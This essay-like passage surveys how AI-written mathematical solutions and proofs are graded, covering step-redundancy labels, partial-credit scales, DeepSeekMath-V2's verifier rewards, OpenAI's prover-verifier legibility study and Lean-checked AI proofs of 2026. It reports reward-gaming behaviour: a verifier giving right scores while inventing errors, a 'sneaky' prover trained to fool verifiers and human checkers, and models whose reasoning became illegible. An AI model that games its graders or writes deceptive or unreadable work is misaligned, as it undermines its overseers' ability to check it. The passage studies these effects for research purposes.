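A defender of the quality reading can say that redundancy is a defect whatever raters think of it. If step 4 of the altered gelato solution is deleted, everything after it still follows. This test doesn't depend on taste, and a solution without padding saves the reader time and the developer computing costs. If this is right, there are more facts about quality than the existence claim needs, and some of them can rank two correct solutions. For instance, the clear solution to the primes problem would rank above a muddled one that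 contained no false steps but repeated itself.

The test flags too much. An editor could delete "There are two ways to solve this equation" and the check at the end of the pencil problem, as well as the line with 0.00125 if the reader is quick with numbers. The test also doesn't identify which step is at fault. Steps 3 and 4 of the altered gelato solution contain the same division, and an editor could delete the calculation from either one but not from both. Marking the later step is a reasonable convention, but the test doesn't require it.

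The deletion test also makes a check's validity depend on whether it finds a mistake, which the solver can't know beforehand. Suppose a solver makes a slip in 5% of divisions, and repeating the division catches four out of five slips without causing new ones. Repeating every division cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%. But in the 95% of cases where the first attempt was right, the repetition finds nothing, so it counts as an error under PRMBench's definition. In the muddled solution to the primes problem, the recount passes the deletion test because it finds the missing 2, which the right answer needs. If a careful solver had all eight primes from the start, the same recount would fail.

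A formal proof language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every line, could make the deletion test exact: remove a line and see whether the proof still passes. But the result would depend on how much the software can fill in by itself, and step labels made with Lean also depend on Lean's conventions. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs steps of written proofs with Lean code and uses failures in the code to find faulty steps. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the Lean code refers to the theorem in a form that the installed library doesn't accept, so the step is labeled "theorem misapplication".

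*LeanPRM* also marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true, while the ProcessBench annotators objected to a gap only if it affected the solution's validity. The researchers think this difference explains most of their verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested that. Too little explanation can therefore make a true step count as an error, as too much can on PRMBench.

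How much explanation is too much seems to depend on the reader. A twelve-year-old may need to see the division twice, while an accountant may not need to see it at all. The OpenAI instructions allowed for such differences by letting labelers stop giving credit at any of several powers of 2. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a reward model for systems that search for information before answering, provides some evidence that such judgments are unstable. It measured agreement between sets of step labels with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added "new useful information". The paper attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of that question. Only a tenth of the sample were reasoning steps, so 0.12 is a rough estimate.

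However, the volunteers scored 80.2 on redundancy in PRMBench, not far below their 84.3 on soundness, so people can recognize the redundant steps that GPT-4o was told to insert. Many of these steps may be blatant, like the repeated division, which tells hardly any reader anything new. Verbatim repetition is probably a defect by any sensible standard. Checks, reminders and intermediate results are harder to classify, and they are common in real solutions.

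Whether a step is redundant depends on the reader, but it is still a matter of fact, not just preference. A given twelve-year-old either can or can't follow the solution without the second division, and a rater who has forgotten what it was like to learn arithmetic can get this wrong. Reward scores could therefore still measure quality, but that quality would depend on both the solution and the reader, and the PRMBench labels don't specify a reader.

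Song and colleagues suggest training process reward models on fewer neutral steps, which Zheng and colleagues counted as correct, so that the models become stricter about redundancy. The suggestion makes sense for a company that pays for every token its model writes, but a company that makes a mathematics tutor has good reason to reject it.

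## Partial credit: grading proofs that are nearly right

Judges at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) mark each proof from 0 to 7, so an incomplete proof can still earn points. A pass/fail check gives 0 to both an argument with one gap and a blank page, so it can't rank failed proofs.

This is also a problem for training, because with GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails or always solves.

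### What a failed proof can earn

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. For some $k$ smaller than $n$, every polynomial of degree $k$ that divides $P$ has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that $P$ has a nonreal root.

The official solution assumes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, divide the seven points among its steps:

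- 1 point for showing that it is enough to consider $n = k+1$
- 2 points for removing one root at a time from $P$, which gives $n$ polynomials that each have a zero in one of $n-2$ positions, so that two of them share a position
- 2 points for deducing that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial can't have roots that are all real and different

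A proof that stops after the second step gets 3 points. One that reaches the conclusion with a flaw in the last step gets at most 5, and one that only tries examples gets none. A pass/fail check would give all three a 0.

### The scales in use

The coarsest scale marks each proof as either correct or incorrect. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues used it for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), in which 13 judges with olympiad experience graded 5,062 proofs by language models. The judges still needed written guidelines on which omissions a correct proof may contain. They could flag borderline verdicts as uncertain, and did so for under 3% of the proofs.

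*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds a middle score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one that is generally correct but has minor errors or omits some details gets 0.5, and one with fatal errors or severe omissions gets 0.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded proofs. The human graders could give any whole number from 0 to 7, but their guidelines describe only four grades: 7 for correct, 6 for almost correct, 1 for partial progress and 0 for incorrect. Models that grade these proofs must choose one of these four categories, a restriction the researchers say is meant to reduce noise.

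Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, used grades from 1 to 4 in their own collection because they expected human graders to be less consistent on the olympiad scale.

The scales treat a proof that would earn 4 olympiad points very differently:

| Scale | Possible grades | A proof worth 4 out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | correct, incorrect | incorrect |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 or 0 |
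| RefGrader | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| IMO-GradingBench prompt | 0, 1, 6, 7 | 1 or 6 |
| Olympiad | 0 to 7 | 4 |

### Two candidates, three rankings

Suppose two candidates each attempt two proofs. Candidate A earns 4 points on both, and candidate B earns 7 on one and 0 on the other. Which of them did better depends on the scale:

| Scale | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 8 | 7 | A |
| Pass/fail, with 6 as the pass mark | 0 | 1 | B |
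| 0/0.5/1, with a 4 taken as 0.5 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0/0.5/1, with a 4 taken as 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 0/1/6/7, with a 4 rounded up to 6 | 12 | 7 | A |
| 0/1/6/7, with a 4 rounded down to 1 | 2 | 7 | B |

These scales differ only in where they place a 4 between a 0 and a 7, inclusive. Suppose a full proof is worth 1, a hopeless one 0 and a half-finished one $v$. Then A has $2v$ and B has 1, so A is ahead exactly when $v$ is more than one half. The value of $v$ is 4/7 on the olympiad scale, just above one half, and 0 on the pass/fail scale.

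The right value of $v$ depends on what the grades are for. Someone who needs a theorem proved would choose B, who has proved one, while a teacher might think A understands more of the course.

Training also depends on $v$, because it optimizes average reward. Suppose a language model can either write a safe proof that always earns 4 points or try a risky idea that earns 7 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. On the olympiad scale, the risky idea has the higher average only if $p$ is above 57%. If a 4 counts as 0.5 and a 7 as 1, $p$ must be above 50%. Under pass/fail, where a 4 earns nothing, any chance of success is enough. Developers who train on different scales could therefore produce models that take different risks, even if their graders rank every pair of proofs the same way.

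### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns from half marks

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek used the three-level scale to train a model to write proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.

The next step was to train a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and gives a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, its reward is

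$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A verifier that scores a proof 1 gets half the reward if the proof deserves 0.5 and none if it deserves 0.

Under this formula, a score of 0.5 may reflect the verifier's uncertainty about a proof rather than the proof's quality, as with the outcome verifiers of 2021. Suppose the verifier can't tell whether a proof is perfect or fatally flawed, and the proof has a 40% chance of deserving 1 (perfect), a 20% chance of deserving 0.5 (nearly correct) and a 40% chance of deserving 0 (fatally flawed). Answering 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.6, while answering 1 or 0 earns 0.5, so the verifier does best by answering 0.5 even though the proof probably isn't nearly correct.

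The reward also has a loophole. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while complaining about errors that aren't there. To close it, the researchers had experts grade the verifier's complaints, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the issues exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became the product

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

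where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the complaints rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the quality figures come from the meta-verifier, whose approval the verifier was trained to win.

Finally, the researchers trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. The verifier gives the proof a score $s$, and the generator gives itself a score $s'$. The reward, for output in the right format, is

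$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ now grades the generator's assessment of its own proof. If that grade is 1, the rewards are:

| Score from the verifier | Score the generator gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A nearly correct proof scores much higher than a hopeless one, so the model can make progress on problems it can't yet solve. The model also gets a higher score for admitting a flaw than for denying it.

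As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. The researchers therefore had the verifier analyze each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the problems it reported. A proof got the lowest score given by enough confirmed analyses, or a 1 if none of the reported problems were confirmed. This procedure replaced all human labeling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

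For the hardest competitions, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, analyzed each proof 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked the top-scoring proof. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, for 83.3% of the points. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, solving eleven of the twelve problems completely and earning 8 of the 10 points on the other, where its proof had minor errors. The best human contestant scored 90. Partial credit mattered more at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where the model fully solved four of the six problems, worth 67%, and part of a fifth raised its score to 73.8%.

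### How far human graders agree

About 10% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus went to two judges, who gave the same verdict on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives $p \approx 5\%$. The calculation assumes that every proof has a correct label for the judges to miss. The researchers have some evidence for this, because most disagreements turned out to involve an error that one judge had overlooked.

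Agreement on exact points is lower. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025 and inserted errors meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two experts gave the same grade to 58% of the 48 resulting solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Ma and colleagues report similar agreement for ProofBench, their collection of 435 proofs by language models. Two experts graded 41% of these proofs and were within one point of each other on 87.5% of that subset.

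Graders disagree more often on a finer scale, so the fall from 90% to 58% doesn't mean that partial credit is arbitrary. A fairer measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. Grades of 7 and 4 count as nine times as bad as grades of 7 and 6. The experts in the USAMO study reached 0.76 out of a possible 1, so most of their disagreements were small.

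These experts had marking schemes. Ma and colleagues consider partial credit without a clear scheme "highly subjective and inconsistent across solutions", and research on mathematics teaching supports them. Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, asked four professors to mark the same seven student proofs out of 10. Their scores differed by at least 3 points on five of the proofs. The professors agreed on what makes a good proof, including logical correctness and clarity, but found it harder to judge how serious an error was and what the student had been thinking.

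Some of this spread comes from what graders assume about the author. A professor who thinks a student merely forgot to write down a step may deduct fewer points than one who thinks the student didn't see it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians arguments that supposedly came from either colleagues or undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author, and most accepted the arguments they believed a colleague had written. This makes sense when assessing what the author knows, but it biases a grade that is meant to measure the text.

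Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*, studied an undergraduate computer science course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem, choosing from a list of rubric items such as degrees of correctness. They chose the same item for the quality of the solution this often, in percent:

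| Part of the problem | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| B | 100.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| C | 73.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| D | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| E | 93.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| All | 86.7 | 67.3 | 62.7 |

The two assistants often disagreed because one had missed an error. The model often disagreed with them because it treated a real error as more serious than they did. It also took marks off for skipped steps that the course allowed. Rereading a proof can settle whether it contains an error, but it can settle whether that error is "major" or "minor" only if the course has defined those words.

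### Models that grade proofs

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested whether cheap models can grade as well as expensive ones. Each model received a problem, a reference solution and a proof from IMO-GradingBench, and graded the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7, where 6 or more is a pass. On 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human pass/fail decision 85.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B matched it 87.5% of the time at about a hundredth of the cost. Failing every proof would have matched the human decision 71.5% of the time.

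The models were less impressive at ranking the proofs. Spearman's rank correlation with the human graders, which is 1 when two graders order the proofs identically, was 0.72 for Claude and 0.62 for GPT-OSS. These figures can't be compared directly with a percentage of agreement, which is on a different scale. The four permitted answers also limit the correlation, because a model can separate a proof worth 3 points from one worth 5 only by calling one a 1 and the other a 6.

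Grayzel then ran three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs and passed a proof only if all three did. This rule agreed with the human decision 87.9% of the time. It passed 45 proofs that human graders had failed, and 32 of those had a human grade of 4 or 5. Grayzel attributes much of this to the scale, since a model that would otherwise give a 4 has to give a 1 or a 6, and a 6 is a pass. That is plausible, but a model that failed to detect the gap in a proof would also have given it a 6 or 7. Letting the models use all eight grades would show which explanation is right.

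A stronger model, GPT-5.5, regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the people on 22 and with the cheap models on 18. Its decision typically depended on a single technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Even when it agreed with the people that the cheap models had wrongly passed a proof, its grade differed from theirs by 2.9 points on average.

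Mahdavi and colleagues found the same weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which separated correct from incorrect proofs well but gave partly correct ones too many points. On a set of IMO and USAMO solutions, its grade was within one point of the human grade only 32% of the time. Giving every proof the most common grade would have been that close 56% of the time.

Marking schemes help models grade proofs, but not enough to match human graders. In Ospanov and colleagues' comparison of 14 models, none reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 even with the official solution and the marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o3 gave 7 points to a proof of a Putnam problem that relied on a false inequality, but only 1 point when it had the official solution and the marking scheme.

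### Changing the marking scheme

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the grader and the human experts use different marking schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the original schemes from the official solutions, and the experts had used them as a guide. The researchers had Gemini write a second set from the same instructions and o3 write a third. They then had o3 grade the ProofBench proofs with each set:

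| Marking schemes | Average error in points | Within one point of the experts | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by Gemini | 0.96 | 76.5% | 0.50 |
| Second set, by Gemini | 1.16 | 70.0% | 0.52 |
| Third set, by o3 | 1.20 | 70.4% | 0.46 |

With either new set of grading schemes, the grades moved further from the experts'. The researchers conclude that accurate grading depends on using much the same scheme as the human graders. But Kendall's tau, which measures how well the grader ranks the proofs of a given problem, barely changed with the second set. The new schemes seem to have changed the points more than the order of the proofs. This suggests that the order isn't just a product of one particular scheme, though the evidence is limited because there were only three proofs per problem.

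Finer grades also help to choose among proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. A grader that only labeled proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs worth 2.48 points on average. Their own grader, ProofGrader, which uses a finer scale, chose proofs worth 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have given 4.62. The finer scale probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because ProofGrader also took the median of five gradings and had the official solution and a marking scheme.

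In the Open Proof Corpus, the finer scale made little difference. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs. Whether it labeled them correct or incorrect or graded them from 0 to 7, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to about 36%. Comparing the proofs in pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results raised it to 47%. Dekoninck's team counted correct proofs, whereas the other team averaged points, so choosing a proof worth 3 points over one worth 0 would improve only the other team's result.

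### Is there a real distance from a full proof?

Someone who thinks reward scores measure quality can reply that a good marking scheme measures how far an attempt is from a full proof, and that this distance is the same whoever grades it. On this view, graders disagree because some of them have measured the distance wrongly.

This is clearly right for some pairs of proofs. One attempt at the USAMO problem might stop after finding two polynomials with a zero in the same position, while another does the same and goes on to find two zeros in a row. The second attempt has a further correct step, so it scores higher under every scheme that gives points for each step, and a grader who ranks it lower has made a mistake. The existence claim therefore applies to comparisons between some failed proofs, as well as between correct and incorrect ones.

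Other pairs have no such order. Suppose a third attempt proves only the last step, that a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row can't have roots that are all real and different. Under the printed scheme it earns 2 points, and the attempt that stops after the second step earns 3. If the scheme gave 4 points for the last step and 1 for each of the others, the third attempt would earn 4 and the other would earn 2. Ma and colleagues tell the model that writes the schemes to give at least 4 points to the main idea, but someone has to decide which idea is the main one.

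The defender can't settle the weights by defining distance as the amount of work left, because that amount depends on who does the work. A student who knows calculus well may find the last step easy and the first three hard, and another student may find the reverse. Wang and colleagues' continuation labels had the same problem, since the chance of finishing from a given step depended on which model continued from it. Mahdavi and colleagues tried weighting steps by how hard they are to think of, and also by the milestones an attempt reaches. Both are sensible measures of progress, but they can rank the same two attempts differently.

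A problem may also have more than one proof. The experts who reviewed Ma and colleagues' marking schemes noticed this with a problem from another American olympiad. The model-written scheme gave points for steps in the official solution, whereas the competition's own scheme gave points for the strength of the bound a contestant proved. A contestant who proved a weaker bound by a different method would get points under the competition's scheme and perhaps none under the model-written one.

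Some attempts take an approach that cannot lead to a proof. DeepSeek-R1's attempted proof of a problem from the 2024 Asian Pacific Mathematical Olympiad relies on the claim that a certain expression is never negative. ProofGrader treated this as a missing justification and gave partial credit. That was a factual error, because the claim is false and cannot be justified.

The reply therefore holds for part of the ranking. Some failed proofs can be ranked just by checking which steps are sound and which gaps can be filled. To rank the rest, someone has to assign weights, much as someone has to write a specification before a program can be right or wrong. Once the weights are set, a grader can misapply them, so a score that tracks them does more than predict what raters like. But a grader can't derive the weights from the mathematics alone, which is a problem for the completeness claim.

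A defender of that claim could avoid the problem by saying that all failed proofs are equally bad. That position is consistent, but it implies that the Putnam answer that earned 8 points out of 10 is no better than a blank page.

An open problem has no official solution from which to write a grading scheme. Ospanov and colleagues note that their method can't grade proofs without one, and that writing a good scheme without a reference solution is an unsolved problem. If a mathematician proves three lemmas towards an open conjecture, nobody may know until someone finishes the proof whether the lemmas are most of it or a dead end.

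## Clarity among correct proofs: a legibility experiment and the machine-checked proofs of 2026

Answer checkers and marking schemes both give every correct solution full marks, however hard it is to follow. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI measured how this kind of reward affects people who have to read the solutions. In 2026, mathematicians faced an extreme version of the problem when AI systems wrote proofs that a computer had checked line by line but hardly anyone could read.

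### Forty-five seconds per solution

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the correct answer.

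The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. The contractors reliably judged solutions from before the training. They were slower on the trained model's solutions and made more mistakes, nearly twice as many according to OpenAI's announcement. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

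Length alone may explain some of this. A reader with 45 seconds will do worse on a long solution even if every line is clear. More time would probably help less with the unintelligible solutions from late in training than with long, clear ones. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that legibility can be measured in many other ways.

### Training against a weaker reader

To keep the solutions readable, the researchers added a weaker language model, the verifier, to the training. It scored the solutions and had about a thousandth of the computing power behind the prover, the model that wrote them. Depending on its prompt, the prover had to write either correct solutions that scored well (the "helpful" role) or wrong ones that did (the "sneaky" role).

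In each round, the researchers first trained a new verifier with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Because that loss does not fix a zero point for each problem's scores, they added a term that pulls the scores towards zero.

Then they trained the prover against this verifier. For each problem the prover wrote a batch of solutions, and subtracting the batch's average score from each solution's score gave a relative score $V'$. The reward was

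$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose that a batch for the primes problem contains four solutions:

| Solution | $V'$ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Muddled and correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
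| Wrong, with a subtle slip | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong, with an obvious slip | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the muddled solution gets no more reward than the wrong ones. Nobody had to label it as muddled, because the verifier gives a low score to a correct solution that it fails to recognize as correct.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors got better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged solutions from before the training. But the helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained on answers alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The contractors also found the sneaky prover's errors harder to catch in later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

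Training with a verifier ten times smaller was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions, but they were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, and they can't rule out that better settings would have helped. A simpler reason may be that a strong verifier doesn't need the explanations that people need. Either way, the researchers set a standard of clarity when they chose the verifier's size, although no rater scored the solutions for clarity.

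Later work found similar problems with legibility in larger models. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, that learned mainly from automatic checks of its answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 models and found that their reasoning was often illegible, especially on hard questions, though their final answers were readable.

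Kirchner and colleagues had suggested letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate explanation for people. This protects readers only if the model writes the explanation well, and the research proofs of 2026 tested that.

### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. Both proofs concern the permanent of a square matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus. VP ≠ VNP means that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix, whereas the determinant needs only polynomially many.

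For the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is $1\cdot 4 - 2\cdot 3 = -2$ and the permanent is $1\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 3 = 10$. For larger matrices, the minus signs allow shortcuts in computing the determinant, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has none. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the proof of this conjecture the most important result in his field so far that year.

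Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a formal proof language. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's comes with 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

### What a Lean check certifies

Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps or the axioms by fixed rules of logic. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies the two proofs to a level considerably beyond what a journal would normally demand.

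The certificate covers only the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem people had in mind. Similarly, a program can meet a specification that doesn't describe what people wanted.

The definitions behind VP ≠ VNP show how a small slip could matter. VP contains families of polynomials that have polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, and that need only polynomially many additions and multiplications. VNP contains certain very large sums of such polynomials. Suppose that someone left the limit on degree out of VP but kept it for VNP. Squaring $x$ repeatedly gives

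$$x \to x^2 \to x^4 \to \cdots \to x^{2^n}$$

in only $n$ multiplications, so this family would belong to VP, but its degree would be too high for VNP. A short Lean proof could then show that the two classes differ without saying anything about the permanent. The kernel would rightly accept it.

Lean files can also prove less than the paper they accompany. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), found that the code for around 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Lean code is still valuable, since the three papers that OpenAI had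 retracted by mid-November, all because of a sign error, had no Lean code.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard set out four questions to ask about such code. The Lean community answered them a week later for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced with the company's model Claude. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives these answers:

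- Does the formal statement match the intended one? Experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in the code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

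The last question is a concern because Lean has had a bug of this kind. Someone could similarly add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by listing the axioms behind the main theorems and finding only Lean's three standard ones.

Computers can answer all of these questions except the first, which needs someone who understands the mathematics. None of the four questions is about whether a reader can follow the proof.

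### Ranking the two proofs

Lean accepts both proofs of VP ≠ VNP, so a reward based on Lean would be the same for both. One can still rank the theorems that they prove, because the two papers give different lower bounds on the number of operations. Anthropic's bound is $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for an $n \times n$ matrix, where $c$ is a positive constant, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. With logarithms to base 2,

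$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}, \qquad 2^{c(\log n)^{5/4}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/4}}.$$

Both bounds exceed every polynomial because the exponent of $n$ keeps growing, though very slowly. If $c$ is 1 in both and $n$ is $2^{4096}$, a number with over 1,200 digits, the exponents are 16 and 8. For large enough matrices, Anthropic's bound is higher whatever the constants, so it implies OpenAI's, but OpenAI's doesn't imply it. This ranking of the results by strength doesn't depend on taste, but it doesn't settle which proof is better.

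Early readers disagreed about whether the proofs use different ideas. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar "from what little I understand so far", because both compress the problem and finish with a diagonalization, a very old method of argument. The Chinese outlet wrote that the companies had taken different routes. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reported that the proofs shared some similar ideas but differed in some key steps.

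Fortnow noted that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, although a long-running research programme had tried to settle the question that way. The proof splits the problem into two cases, handling one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other with diagonalization. Fortnow doubted that this would help settle whether P equals NP, because it gives no technique for dealing with the full power of ordinary computation. 张 quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who called the work a powerful tool for studying the difficulty of computational problems but said that how widely it applies remains to be seen.

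These are judgments of importance, novelty and use. Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow compared the two papers for clarity, and no one else seems to have done so. When Anthropic released its proof, no mathematician had read it in full. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Claude wrote the paper and Anthropic's researchers helped to improve its presentation. Those improvements could not have affected the result of the Lean check.

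### Correct and unreadable

Mathematicians had much more to say about the clarity of other AI proofs. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published messages from Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the paper, which came with a Lean certificate, "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't apply, and many of the citations were irrelevant. When she wanted the basic properties of one construction, she asked an AI model, which had to put them together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

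Within one evening, Moshkovitz had judged the paper highly original but very poorly explained. The proof uses a strange new code, which she called "alien craziness", and she thought mathematicians had a lot to learn from it. She also suspected there might be another proof based on a code she considered more natural.

Others had similar trouble with the October release. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch wrote that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. Fortnow, who shares the blog with Gasarch, asked Claude for a better account of the Unique Games proof and got one. If the new version is also correct, it differs from the original only in clarity, which the Lean check does not measure.

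Fortnow also partly defended messy proofs. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) points out that human mathematicians often write badly too, especially in early drafts. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad until every step seemed correct. But when his advisor, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow couldn't give any. He understood the result properly only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

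Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean with no paper to explain them. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, a written version ran to 60,000 pages. He made the Lean version as long as he could because "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway," and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. PRMBench would have labeled such padding as errors, but it doesn't affect whether Lean accepts the proof.

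The Lean community congratulated Alpöge and looked forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. Aaronson expected that work to take years and wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of Alessandro Masullo's own attempt to prove the hypothesis. Readers working with AI models reported problems in it within hours. A reader would choose Alpöge's proof to find out whether the hypothesis is true, but might well have started with Masullo's draft when looking for an argument to study.

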